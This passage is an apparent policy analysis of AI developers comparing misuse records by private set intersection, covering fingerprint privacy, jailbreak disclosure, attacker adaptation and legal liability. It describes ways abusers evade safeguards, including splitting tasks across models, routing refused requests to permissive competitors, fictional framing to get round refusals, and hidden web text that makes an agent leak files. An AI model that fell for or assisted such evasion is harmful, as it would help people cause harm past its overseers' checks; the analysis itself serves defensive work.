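No setting in the table gives both accurate matching and a strong privacy guarantee for the whole prompt. Even the noisiest has a worst-case budget of 192, and at a budget of 0.1 per bit, the correct paraphrase was never the closest match in a log of 50,000 entries. *BinaryShield* states the budget only per bit and doesn't recommend a value. It says the noise makes reconstructing the prompt practically impossible, but acknowledges that its tests didn't assess this.

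A recipient could easily check a guess at the original text. It has the same embedding model, so it can compute the noiseless fingerprint of any text and compare it with the one it received. The right text's fingerprint would differ in about 92 bits and an unrelated text's in about 384. Swapping hashed email addresses is unsafe for the same reason, except that here a guess doesn't have to be exact. A close guess will usually differ in fewer bits than a poor one, so an attacker can improve a guess step by step.

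Sending the same prompt repeatedly would make the attack easier if each copy's fingerprint had new noise. With five copies, an attacker could take the most common value of each bit and reduce the number of wrong bits from about 92 to 11. A service can prevent this by saving the first noisy fingerprint and reusing it.

### Recovering text from embeddings

Early attacks on embeddings recovered only a jumble of words, according to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025). Newer ones can sometimes recover the exact text. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted a tool that repeatedly corrects its own guesses. From the embeddings of one commercial OpenAI model, it recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitals and spacing. The texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, and a long jailbreak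 would probably be harder to recover in full. But an attacker might not need every word to understand how a jailbreak works or what a user was asking about.

These attacks need either access to the embedding model or leaked texts with their embeddings, according to the overview in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026). Every company in a fingerprint-sharing group would already have access to the model.

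The evidence is mixed on whether adding noise to embeddings prevents recovery of the original text. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) presents an attack that trains one network to remove the noise and another to reconstruct the text. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026), attacks recovered no meaningful wording from noisy embeddings that combined several words. BinaryShield's fingerprints keep only one bit per number, so they contain less information than full embeddings, and neither result establishes how safe they are. Until someone tests them directly, developers should treat a fingerprint as sensitive text, especially if the prompt came from a customer whom the system flagged by mistake.

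Fuzzy PSI would reduce this risk by keeping fingerprints hidden from companies with no similar prompt. The companies could then leave out the random noise, which would make the matches more accurate. Judging by Rausch and colleagues' measurements, checking one 768-bit fingerprint against about 131,000 others would take around three seconds. That is fast enough to check 100 new jailbreaks a day, but not to compare every suspicious prompt.

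### When developers disagree about severity

Even a reliable matching method will miss a jailbreak that one company left off its list. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out that developers grade jailbreaks by their own criteria, often without publishing them. One company may give its highest rating to a jailbreak that another considers minor. Companies also have a reason to choose lower grades, because admitting that a serious jailbreak worked can damage their reputation.

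Suppose developers A and B agree to compare only severe jailbreaks. Both have seen the same prompt, but only A rates it as severe. B leaves the prompt off its list, so the protocol finds no match, and A may wrongly conclude that B has never seen it. A count of shared jailbreaks would be too low for the same reason.

Companies A and B could also have good reason to grade the same prompt differently, even if they use identical criteria. The prompt might get dangerous instructions from A's model but only a vague answer from B's.

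A shared standard would help with the differences that come from the criteria. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, has published a Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, but it covers only cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar standards for other catastrophic risks. They also propose an independent organisation to grade reports consistently and notify every affected developer.

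Until then, developers could enter every jailbreak they have confirmed, whatever its grade. Each company could attach its grade and the name of the affected model to the entry, as with categories of ban. A would then learn that B had seen the prompt but considered it minor, and could ask why.

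## What happens when attackers know that developers compare records?

Attackers who know that developers compare records will change whatever is easy to change, which includes most of what PSI can match exactly. Comparing records would still catch careless attackers and hinder those who need many verified accounts. It would miss anyone who divides a task among developers so that none of them sees anything wrong.

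### What it costs to replace each kind of record

In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked indicators by how much trouble blocking them causes an attacker, and called the ranking the Pyramid of Pain. According to the security company SOCRadar, he added the lowest level, file hashes, a year later. Above file hashes, in ascending order, are IP addresses, domain names, the traces that an attack leaves on a network or computer, the attacker's software tools, and techniques.

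An attacker can give a malicious file a new hash by changing one byte. But *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1*, a guide from Sqrrl, the company where Bianco worked, calls techniques "sticky and expensive" to change. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) concludes that defenders make evasion harder by detecting attacks higher up the pyramid.

A similar ranking for AI misuse might look like this. The times and prices are rough estimates.

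| Record | How an abuser replaces it | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Switches to another proxy or VPN server | Seconds |
| Email address | Opens a new account | Minutes, usually free |
| Prompt wording | Has a model rewrite it, then checks that it still works | Minutes |
| Domain | Registers another and moves the site | An hour and about $10 |
| Phone number or card | Rents a number or creates a virtual card | Minutes and a small fee, given a supplier |
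| Verified identity | Uses another person's documents or verified account | Depends on finding such people |
| Technique | Finds another way past the safeguards | Hours to months, and it may fail |

The top and bottom of Bianco's ranking, which orders indicators by how hard they are for attackers to change, also apply to AI misuse. Prompt wording belongs near the bottom, with file hashes, and techniques stay at the top. But the ranking has no place for a verified identity, because network attackers don't register with their victims. Most people who misuse a commercial AI model need an account, so developers can ask them for a verified identity, which is fairly hard to replace.

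AI also makes the upper levels of Bianco's pyramid easier to replace. Anthropic described a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rewrote it until none did. Bianco placed tools just below techniques because attackers had to spend time building new tools, and this group had automated much of that work. Techniques are getting easier to replace too. The lab that tested thousands of ways to extract Claude's reasoning needed only a few to work.

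Attackers sometimes keep reusing text that they could easily change. Alibaba's copying campaign inserted the same fixed prompt into every request, and some influence operations reused their instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Ordinary PSI could match such text for months, although the attackers could rewrite it in minutes and probably would once they realised it was getting them banned.

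### How quickly entries go out of use

An entry that attackers will eventually replace can still be useful if developers share it in time. Suppose an entry is equally likely to go out of use in any hour, however old it is. If its mean life is L, the share of such entries still in use after a delay d is

e^(−d/L)

The lifetimes and delays below are illustrative inputs, not measurements.

| Mean life | After 1 hour | After 1 day | After 1 week | After 30 days |
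|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 85% | under 2% | almost none | almost none |
| 1 day | 96% | 37% | 0.1% | almost none |
| 7 days | 99% | 87% | 37% | 1% |
| 30 days | over 99% | 97% | 79% | 37% |
| 1 year | over 99% | over 99% | 98% | 92% |

A daily comparison would work well for entries that stay useful for a month but would miss nearly all of those that stay useful for only six hours. The delay runs from when A records an entry to when B acts on it, including any review by staff. If a person takes two days to check each ban before sharing it, faster PSI would hardly shorten the delay.

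Published measurements give only a rough idea of how long attackers use an address or link. *Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness* (2023) gives daily update rates of 3% for one public blacklist and 2% for another. If those are the shares of entries that drop off each day, an entry stays for an average of about 33 days on the first list and 50 on the second. However, a blacklist may keep an address long after the attacker has abandoned it. *Catch Me (On Time) If You Can* (2019) timed how long malicious links from Twitter stayed on Google's Safe Browsing blacklist and found that longer stays were rarer. A link's time on that list may also differ from the time attackers used it.

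*On the Dynamics of IP Address Allocation and Availability of End-Hosts* (2010) found that more than 60% of the computers it studied kept a single IP address during the two-month study. Some of the others changed address at regular intervals, typically every 24 hours. Attackers who rent access to many household connections can switch much faster.

A few malicious sources last a very long time. In *A Decade of Mal-Activity Reporting*, Zhao, Ikram and colleagues (2019) analysed 51.6 million reports of malicious activity from 2007 to 2017. Most of the 662,000 addresses had about one report a week while active, but 200 had more than 10,000. Phishing sources were the quickest to reappear after dropping out of the reports.

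With such a mixture, the mean can be misleading. If half the entries last six hours on average and the other half 60 days, the overall mean is about 30 days. The formula would predict that 97% are still in use after a day, but the true figure is 50%, because nearly all the short-lived entries are no longer in use.

An expired entry can still help B investigate. If the entry includes a date, B can look for accounts that used the same address that day. One of them may still be open even though its owner has since switched to another address. Attackers can't change what is already in B's logs, so this works for as long as B keeps them.

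### How banned users return

Developers have published individual cases of banned users returning, but no general figures on how quickly they return. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. A list of its old email addresses would not have caught the new accounts, so a match would have depended on the operator reusing some other identifier.

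Attackers do keep some identifying details after they are exposed. Stop News, a Russian influence operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2024, later returned to ChatGPT while still running websites that posed as the same news outlets. Operations have a reason to keep a brand, because a new one starts with no audience, though Stop News's main account on X had only 172 followers to lose. OpenAI also linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed to one that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. It did so from Anthropic's detailed public report, without needing to compare lists.

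Returning users also learn from what gave them away. OpenAI wrote that scam centres very often try to restart after a ban, with some changes to their behaviour. One asked ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes, which many people online had come to see as a sign of AI writing. According to the French agency VIGINUM, Stop News used far fewer AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta published reports on it. This suggests that the operators read the reports, though they may have had other reasons for the change.

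Other attackers plan for bans in advance. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes an internal document in which Chinese operators planned to create backup Facebook accounts and keep their accounts' activities separate so that Facebook wouldn't notice the coordination. The same precautions would work against a comparison between AI developers.

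If A bans Chen on Monday and B closes his account on Tuesday, Chen may guess that the companies compare records. He could test this with disposable accounts, varying what they have in common and seeing which ones B closes. After a few attempts, he would know roughly which identifiers matter and how long a match takes.

B can make such tests less informative by waiting a random time before acting, but that gives Chen longer to do harm. B could also follow Lantern's rule and close the account only for what Chen has done on B's own service. Chen would then find it harder to tell whether a match had contributed to the closure.

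B might hesitate to tell a wrongly matched user such as Dana which type of identifier matched, because Chen would get the same explanation. But if Chen can find out by sacrificing a few accounts, withholding it from Dana gives B little protection.

### Tasks divided among developers

PSI can't help when neither developer has recorded anything. Suppose Chen divides a harmful task between A's model and B's so that neither part looks harmful. Neither company bans him or flags his prompts, so neither has an entry about him to compare:

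∅ ∩ ∅ = ∅

A faster or more secure protocol, or fuzzy matching, would return the same result. Even if the companies compared every prompt they received, the two parts might have nothing in common.

This has no real counterpart in cybersecurity blacklists. An attacker who probes several universities leaves the same address in all their logs, and the Canadian detection rule relies on that repetition. AI developers could try something similar by including all their customers in the comparison, but many people have accounts with three AI companies. Even if Chen had given each company the same details, his name would be one among a vast number of innocent ones.

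Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people could combine models to do harmful tasks even when each model was safe on its own. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that dividing a task gave attackers a modest advantage on cybersecurity questions and a larger one on biology questions.

Developers have since seen people divide work within a single service. Anthropic described a missile-building team in Yemen that spread its work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole purpose. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer broke the work into smaller pieces. Anthropic's investigators could put the pieces together because all of the pieces were on Anthropic's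 own servers. If the work had been spread over three companies, each would have had only part of the evidence.

The dating-app network came close to this situation, since it used different companies' models for different jobs. The instructions given to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation revealed that the operator was deceiving its customers for money. PSI would have found no match before Anthropic's investigation, because nobody had listed the operator yet.

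The developer of the virologists' platform added a feature that sent requests to a competitor's more permissive model if Claude would refuse them. Anthropic wouldn't see those requests, and the competitor might not regard them as misuse, so this is another way that both companies could end up with no misuse records to compare.

Restricting access may work better here than comparing records. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting models with dangerous capabilities to vetted users and approved uses. Anthropic came to a similar conclusion about advanced biology after finding that its classifiers couldn't reliably identify a researcher's intent. Chen must pass the vetting before he can use such a model for any part of his task, even if that part looks harmless. The burden falls mainly on legitimate researchers, who have to apply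 for access and wait.

### Models that nobody monitors

Chen could also stop using commercial services. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no company can see the prompts or close an account. The model's developer then has no record of that use to compare. Companies that host open-weight models for paying customers have accounts and could take part, but their customers can leave too.

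OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. Two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. The user also described wider operations that ran the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on local computers.

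A ban may also come too late. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so the ban didn't stop it from working.

But many abusers go to a lot of trouble to keep using commercial models. The virologists' platform rebuilt its access to Claude after the ban, and Alibaba's campaign used more than 3,500 fake accounts on its busiest day. Even the Chinese operators with the Facebook plan, who could have used a Chinese model, chose ChatGPT to write posts against American AI, and OpenAI couldn't tell why.

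How much an abuser loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on the task. Someone who wants short political comments or translations would probably lose little quality, while someone who needs the best available model for difficult biology or hacking would lose more. A shared ban would therefore hold back the second person more than the first.

Developers also lose information when an abuser leaves. OpenAI learned that the campaign against Takaichi had gone ahead, but only because the user came back for help with the report. If a shared ban had already driven the user to a local model, OpenAI would have missed that. This is a reason to watch some accounts for a while before closing them, though waiting is hard to justify if the user could do serious harm in the meantime.

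### What is harder to change

Identity checks make every new account harder to open. This matters most to people who need thousands of accounts, but even someone who needs only one must find another identity after each ban. The comparison would work only if both developers ran the checks and recorded the same detail, such as a document number.

Criminals already have ways around identity checks. According to Anthropic, the Russian-speaking criminal who stole an AI vendor's keys also used automation to pass identity checks at online exchanges and marketplaces, and stored the verified accounts for later use. The criminal also sent victims to fake sites that passed their details to a real identity check, then took over the verified sessions. If AI developers relied on verified identities, some matches would again point to victims.

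Many attackers are also careless. OpenAI found that one of a group of Chinese-language accounts it had banned was registered with an email address that had reportedly been used to send phishing messages. PSI could have found that match if OpenAI had compared its accounts with a security company's list of phishing senders. One of the hackers in Anthropic's September report left his own server's address exposed, along with passwords in his code.

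These examples probably make attackers look more careless than they are, because developers can describe only the people they caught. Someone who used a fresh email, card and connection for every account may never appear in a threat report.

Even a careful attacker may reuse infrastructure when in a hurry. The criminal who defeated the identity checks also attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days from the same infrastructure. If the attacks were evenly spread, seven or eight companies had been hit by the end of the first day. PSI could have shown those companies that they had an address in common. The other 22 or so wouldn't have had the address in their logs yet, so they would have needed an open warning.

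Attack techniques are the most useful thing to share, because a developer can train its defences to recognise variants it hasn't seen. Peng and colleagues tested this in *Rapid Response* (2024). They took one example of each jailbreak strategy, had a model generate many similar ones, and trained a classifier on the results. The classifier cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for attacks of the same kind and more than 15 for less similar attacks.

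Developers have since begun to learn routinely from attacks. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, then extended its detectors to cover risky patterns of behaviour it found. Using a new email address doesn't help an attacker evade these detectors. But as Anthropic's defences improved, the labs copying Claude kept finding new ways to extract its reasoning, so each round of training helps only temporarily.

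Better defences at one company can also push attackers to another. Zhipu, for example, first tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up because its safeguards got in the way. Anthropic then saw Zhipu's staff move to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they considered the safeguards weaker. If the developers had shared what they knew about Zhipu's methods, the other company could have prepared for those methods.

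PSI is poorly suited to sharing jailbreak techniques. A developer that has never seen a technique needs an example to train on, but PSI would return only examples the developer already has. The Frontier Model Forum's members can send each other jailbreaks directly, as they already do.

The assumption that attackers will reuse the same values therefore fails for IP addresses, emails and exact prompts, at least for attackers who know about the comparison and take a few minutes to prepare. It holds better for verified identities, and for attackers too rushed to replace their other identifiers. Techniques last longer than most identifiers, but developers can share techniques without PSI.

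The first comparison might well be the most productive, because it would cover years of records about people who had no reason to expect one. Announcing it in advance wouldn't change those records. Chen could abandon his old accounts, but both companies would still have the card he used last March on file.

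## Who carries the legal risk when developers compare records?

Each AI developer would carry most of the legal risk. An American law protects companies that share data about cyberattacks, but it covers only some of what AI developers record. A developer can also learn something about a customer from a match, and a court may later expect it to have acted on that information.

### What the law protects in cybersecurity

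Companies that share indicators are usually victims of the same attackers, so they have little reason to sue one another. They may still worry that a customer will sue over privacy, or that regulators will treat cooperation between competitors as an antitrust violation. The US Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which created a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from liability for specified conduct.

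Whether the safe harbour applies depends on three terms in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020):

- A cybersecurity threat is an act that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or the data on it. An act that only breaches a consumer's terms of service doesn't count.
- A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify such things as malicious scanning, a security vulnerability or a way of defeating a security control.
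- A cybersecurity purpose is the protection of a system or its data from a threat or vulnerability.

The U.S. Code sets out the protections and their limits in *Protection from liability* (2024), *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, and *Construction and preemption*.

| Subject | Protection | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Courts must promptly dismiss a suit over sharing or receiving an indicator | The shield doesn't mention what the recipient then does to a customer |
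| Antitrust | Competitors may exchange indicators and help each other investigate threats | Boycotts and exchanges of customer lists get no protection |
| State law | The Act overrides state laws that restrict the sharing it authorises | Contracts stay in force, including terms of service |
| Duty to act | Receiving an indicator creates no duty under the Act to warn anyone or respond | Duties under other laws may remain |
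| Taking part | A company faces no liability under the Act for staying out | The rule covers only activities that the Act authorises |

Before sharing an indicator, a company must also remove anything it knows to be personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. If Chen sent malware from his own email address, developer A could probably leave the address in. If he paid for his account with Dana's stolen card, A would have to decide whether her card number is directly related to the threat. Removing the number would protect Dana, but A would lose the value most likely to produce a match. The Act doesn't deal with encrypted matching, so it's unclear whether A "shares" an entry that B can't read. A would be safer removing unrelated personal information from the whole list before running PSI.

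Congress wrote the Act to last ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Congress has since renewed it for short periods, but it has lapsed a handful of times, according to Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*. The latest renewal extended it to 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

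Only the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include limits on government pressure on social media companies. On 8 December, three days before the deadline, the House introduced a spending bill with another short extension.

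If the law lapses, a company keeps its protection for anything it has already shared. But developers that compare lists every day would immediately lose protection for new comparisons, so they would need to be ready to stop. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share intelligence, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting, and AI developers would be starting too.

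### Which AI records the Act covers

The Act doesn't specifically address AI, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Daniel believes there is a good argument that the Act's definitions cover much of what AI companies need, but he would still like Congress to add terms for things like distillation attacks.

Some jailbreaks fit the definitions well. For example, hidden text on a web page that makes an AI agent send a company's files to a stranger defeats a control that protects confidential data. The playbook used to get Claude to help break into Mexican government networks probably fits too. Those networks belonged to someone else, but the Act doesn't require the sharing company to own the system it wants to protect.

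A jailbreak that extracts instructions for growing a pathogen is harder to fit. The safeguard it defeats exists to protect people, and the model keeps running normally with all its data intact. A lawyer could argue that making a model act against its operator's instructions harms the "integrity" of an information system. A developer that shared the jailbreak on this basis would be relying on a court to read "integrity" broadly.

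Fraudulent accounts vary in the same way. Someone who uses a stolen API key has gained unauthorised access to a system, so the key and the address it was used from probably qualify for protection. Someone who opens an account under a false name to get round a regional restriction may have breached only the terms of service, and the Act excludes breaches of consumer terms. Business customers usually sign different terms, so the exclusion may not apply to them.

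Copying campaigns fall somewhere between these two cases. The fake accounts breach the developer's terms, but the labs behind them have also tried to extract the developer's hidden reasoning, which looks more like an attack on confidential information. A single ban list could therefore contain some entries that the Act covers and others that it doesn't. PSI would compare them all the same way, so developers would have to separate them beforehand.

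The Act doesn't cover a record of a user who sought help with violence, because such a user threatens people and not an information system. Two developers that compared these records would have neither the Act's protection from lawsuits nor its antitrust exemption. They also couldn't rely on its rule that receiving an indicator creates no duty to act, although this is the kind of record most likely to raise the question of whether the recipient has such a duty.

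### When the injured person is a stranger

A university that ignores a warning about an attacker mainly puts its own network at risk. The victim of AI misuse is usually a third party, who may never have used the model but can still sue the company that made it. The Frontier Model Forum's members can agree on how to use each other's information, but their agreement can't stop an injured outsider from suing.

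The lawsuits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, test what a developer owes to people harmed by its users. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but that she opened another and kept using the service.

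On 29 April, the law firm Edelson PC (2026) filed seven suits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in California, alleging negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, and product liability. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports that another 30 plaintiffs brought the total to 37 claims. British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

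The newer private suits allege, more specifically, that officials responsible for public relations overrode the safety team, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI says its reviewers did not identify "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for contacting the police, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*. Altman had written to the community in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted the police.

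OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). On 7 December it argued that it had no legal duty to warn the police. It told the court that it doesn't have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). It added that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

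The comparison with psychotherapists comes from *Tarasoff*, which California's Supreme Court decided in 1976. American law seldom requires anyone to protect a stranger from a third person, but the court made an exception for therapists because of their special relationship with the patient. The plaintiffs will have an easier case if the judge finds a similar relationship between OpenAI and its user, or finds that ChatGPT contributed to the harm.

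The court had not ruled on either question when OpenAI filed its December motion. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley decided a narrower dispute. She refused to seal the shooter's conversations as a whole and allowed only limited redactions, including for advice on making weapons.

PSI would not have affected the first ban or the second account, because both accounts were with OpenAI. The case is relevant to comparisons between developers because the plaintiffs treat the ban as evidence of what OpenAI knew.

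### Knowing too much and knowing too little

Suppose developer A bans Chen for asking how to attack a school, and he moves to developer B. If the companies don't compare records, B can truthfully say it didn't know about the ban. Comparing them gives B a dated record showing that another developer had banned him. Encryption can't prevent this, because B runs PSI to find such matches. If Chen later harms someone, the victim's lawyers could ask for that record as evidence.

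How much the match proves depends on what A attached to the entry. B learns very little from a match with nothing attached, since developers ban millions of accounts and few of their owners can have been planning a murder. B would learn much more from a label such as "threat of violence". The label would help B's investigators decide which case to open first, and also help a plaintiff argue that B should have foreseen the attack.

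Joining a comparison could also create a duty that B didn't have before. American courts sometimes hold that a company that takes on protecting others must do it with reasonable care, even if it didn't have to start. If B told the public that it checks customers against other developers' bans, then left Chen's match unread for a month, a plaintiff could use the announcement against it.

Refusing to compare records also carries legal risk. In 1928 two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off the American coast. Neither tug had a working radio that could have picked up the weather warnings. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand ruled against the owners of the two tugs even though most tug owners didn't supply radios, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new safety device. A plaintiff could make the same argument against AI developers that had a cheap way to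 compare bans and didn't use it.

In a later case, Hand expressed reasonable care as an inequality. A company is negligent if it fails to take a precaution when

burden < probability × loss

Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewing every match would remove a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of $100 million in harm. That review would be worth $100,000 a year. For the imaginary developer with 100 million users, reviewing everyone with a single match took about 17,500 hours, or $875,000 at $50 an hour. Reviewing only users who also had a strong independent signal took about 430 hours, or $21,500. This narrower review would catch half as many abusers, so it might be worth only $50,000, but that is still more than it costs. On these figures, B would be careless to skip the narrower review but not to skip the full one.

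The calculation only shows how careful a company must be once it owes someone a duty, and OpenAI disputes that it owes one. The 2015 Act also protects companies that choose not to take part in sharing cyber indicators, but not those that decline to compare records of violent users.

A law that required developers to report what they find could make them less willing to look. De Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, raised this objection to rules that require reporting without requiring monitoring. For example, American companies must report child sexual abuse material they detect but don't have to search for it. A developer that expects every match to bring new obligations has a similar reason to avoid finding matches.

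At present, a developer probably faces less legal risk if it hasn't seen records about violence. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases rely on what OpenAI's own staff had read, and a company without such information would be harder to sue. A court that accepted the tugboat argument could change that, but it would first have to find that developers owe a duty to strangers, and then that this duty includes checking competitors' bans.

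This incentive is unfortunate because the matches that create the most legal exposure may also be the ones that could save a life. A developer can reduce its exposure by deciding in advance who reviews a match, how quickly, and what justifies calling the police. De Mello Barreto notes that American privacy law already permits disclosure in an emergency if a provider reasonably believes that someone faces immediate danger of death or serious injury. A developer that followed a sensible procedure could still be wrong about Chen, but it would be able to show that it took the warning seriously.

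Congress could extend the Act's no-duty rule to all misuse records. Developers would then face less legal risk from a match, but a victim might have no remedy against a company that read a clear warning and ignored it. A narrower rule could protect only companies that review matches within a set time.

### Jailbreak lists as evidence

When developers compare jailbreaks, each entry is an admission that someone got past a model's safeguards, which can hurt the developer in court and damage its reputation.

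The magazine Mother Jones reported, according to CP24's summary, that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on how to get round its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. If a developer had entered this technique in a shared list six months before an attack, lawyers for the victims would ask why it still worked. The 2015 Act might protect the developer from a suit over sharing the jailbreak, but not from one over failing to fix the model.

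Some of the safeguards against cheating in PSI would strengthen the evidence against a developer. If a developer publishes a commitment to its list, anyone who later obtains the list can check that a particular jailbreak was on it when the commitment was published. A plaintiff could use this to show that the developer knew about a weakness by that date.

A developer could protect itself by adding a jailbreak to the records it submits for comparison only after fixing it. Its own users would be no worse off, but other developers would get the warning later, and some might remain exposed to an attack the first developer already understood. The developer could also leave out the most embarrassing cases, and the other developers would have no way to tell.

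### When a shared ban becomes a boycott

Antitrust law generally leaves a company free to choose its customers, but it restricts agreements between competitors about whom to serve. If B reads its own logs and closes Chen's account, it has made its own decision. But if A and B agree that each will close any account the other has closed, they risk a group boycott claim. The claim would be stronger if the companies controlled a service the customer needed to stay in business. A small software firm that lost access to every leading American model in one week might be able to make that argument.

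Sharing information about dishonest customers is much easier to defend. In *Cement Manufacturers* (1925), the US Supreme Court considered a trade association whose members told one another about their contracts for particular building jobs. Some contractors had been ordering the full amount of cement for one job from each of several makers, so they could take the extra if the price rose. The members also exchanged lists of customers who were behind on their payments. The Court found nothing unlawful in either practice, and the members had not agreed on how to treat a listed customer.

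AI developers could follow the same rule as Lantern's members, with B deciding for itself what to do about each match. B's staff should be free to leave a matched account open, and should sometimes do so. If B closed every matched account without reviewing it, it would be hard to convince a court that B was deciding independently.

The 2015 Act's antitrust exemption helps less here than it first appears to, because it covers exchanges of indicators but not boycotts or exchanges of customer lists. If B enters all its current customers to catch Chen, it can argue that no list changed hands, since A sees at most the matches. That argument would look weak if A had filled its own list with companies it wanted as clients. Comparing only banned customers would avoid most of this problem.

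Customers may treat cooperation between AI companies on safety as collusion. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The suit isn't about sharing misuse records, and a slowdown affects every customer, while a ban affects only the customer who is banned.

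Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, which Meserole has also sought.

Developers would learn from guidance what regulators are unlikely to challenge. Guidance wouldn't prevent a private lawsuit like the subscribers', although a judge might take it into account. An exemption could prevent one, but it could also protect companies that cited misuse records as an excuse to shut out a rival's customers. Guidance may well be enough for a comparison that is limited to serious bans and leaves each company free to ignore the result.

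### Does encrypted matching still disclose personal data?

PSI reduces how much personal data the companies reveal, but it doesn't take the comparison outside privacy law.

In the United States, the main federal law at issue is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts what companies that provide communication or data-storage services to the public may do with the contents of customers' messages. The rules are looser for account records, such as names and email addresses. A provider may give these records to another private company, but it generally needs legal process or an exception to give them to the government.

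If the 1986 Act applies to chatbots, developers could compare banned email addresses more easily than prompts. They could disclose a prompt only under an exception, such as the user's consent or the protection of their own rights and property. Companies usually seek consent through their privacy policies, but de Mello Barreto notes that critics often question whether this is legally sufficient.

Whether the 1986 Act applies at all is unsettled. OpenAI cited the Act to try to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed, and Corley found that the company hadn't shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She was deciding whether to seal documents, so another court could decide differently after fuller argument.

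The choice of protocol may also affect legal risk. With ordinary PSI, the recipient learns only that someone used the same words on the other service. With fuzzy PSI, the recipient can receive the other company's version of a prompt, which looks much more like disclosing a message. BinaryShield's fingerprints may raise the same concern, and every participant receives them.

European law covers more of the comparison. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), processing includes almost anything a company does with personal data, so A processes Chen's data as soon as it scrambles his email address, even if B finds no match. A therefore needs a legal basis, most likely legitimate interests, which requires the processing to be necessary and its purpose to outweigh the effect on the people concerned. PSI helps A meet this test because it reveals fewer people than swapping lists would.

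Whether B also receives personal data is a separate question. The EU Court of Justice considered a similar one in *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025 under a parallel law for EU institutions. After a Spanish bank failed, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, collected comments from shareholders and creditors. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each person's name, and kept the information linking the codes to the names.

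The Court held that such data isn't automatically personal data for everyone who receives it. That depends on whether the recipient has means it could reasonably use to identify the person. But the Board could identify everyone itself, so it had to tell them who would receive their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

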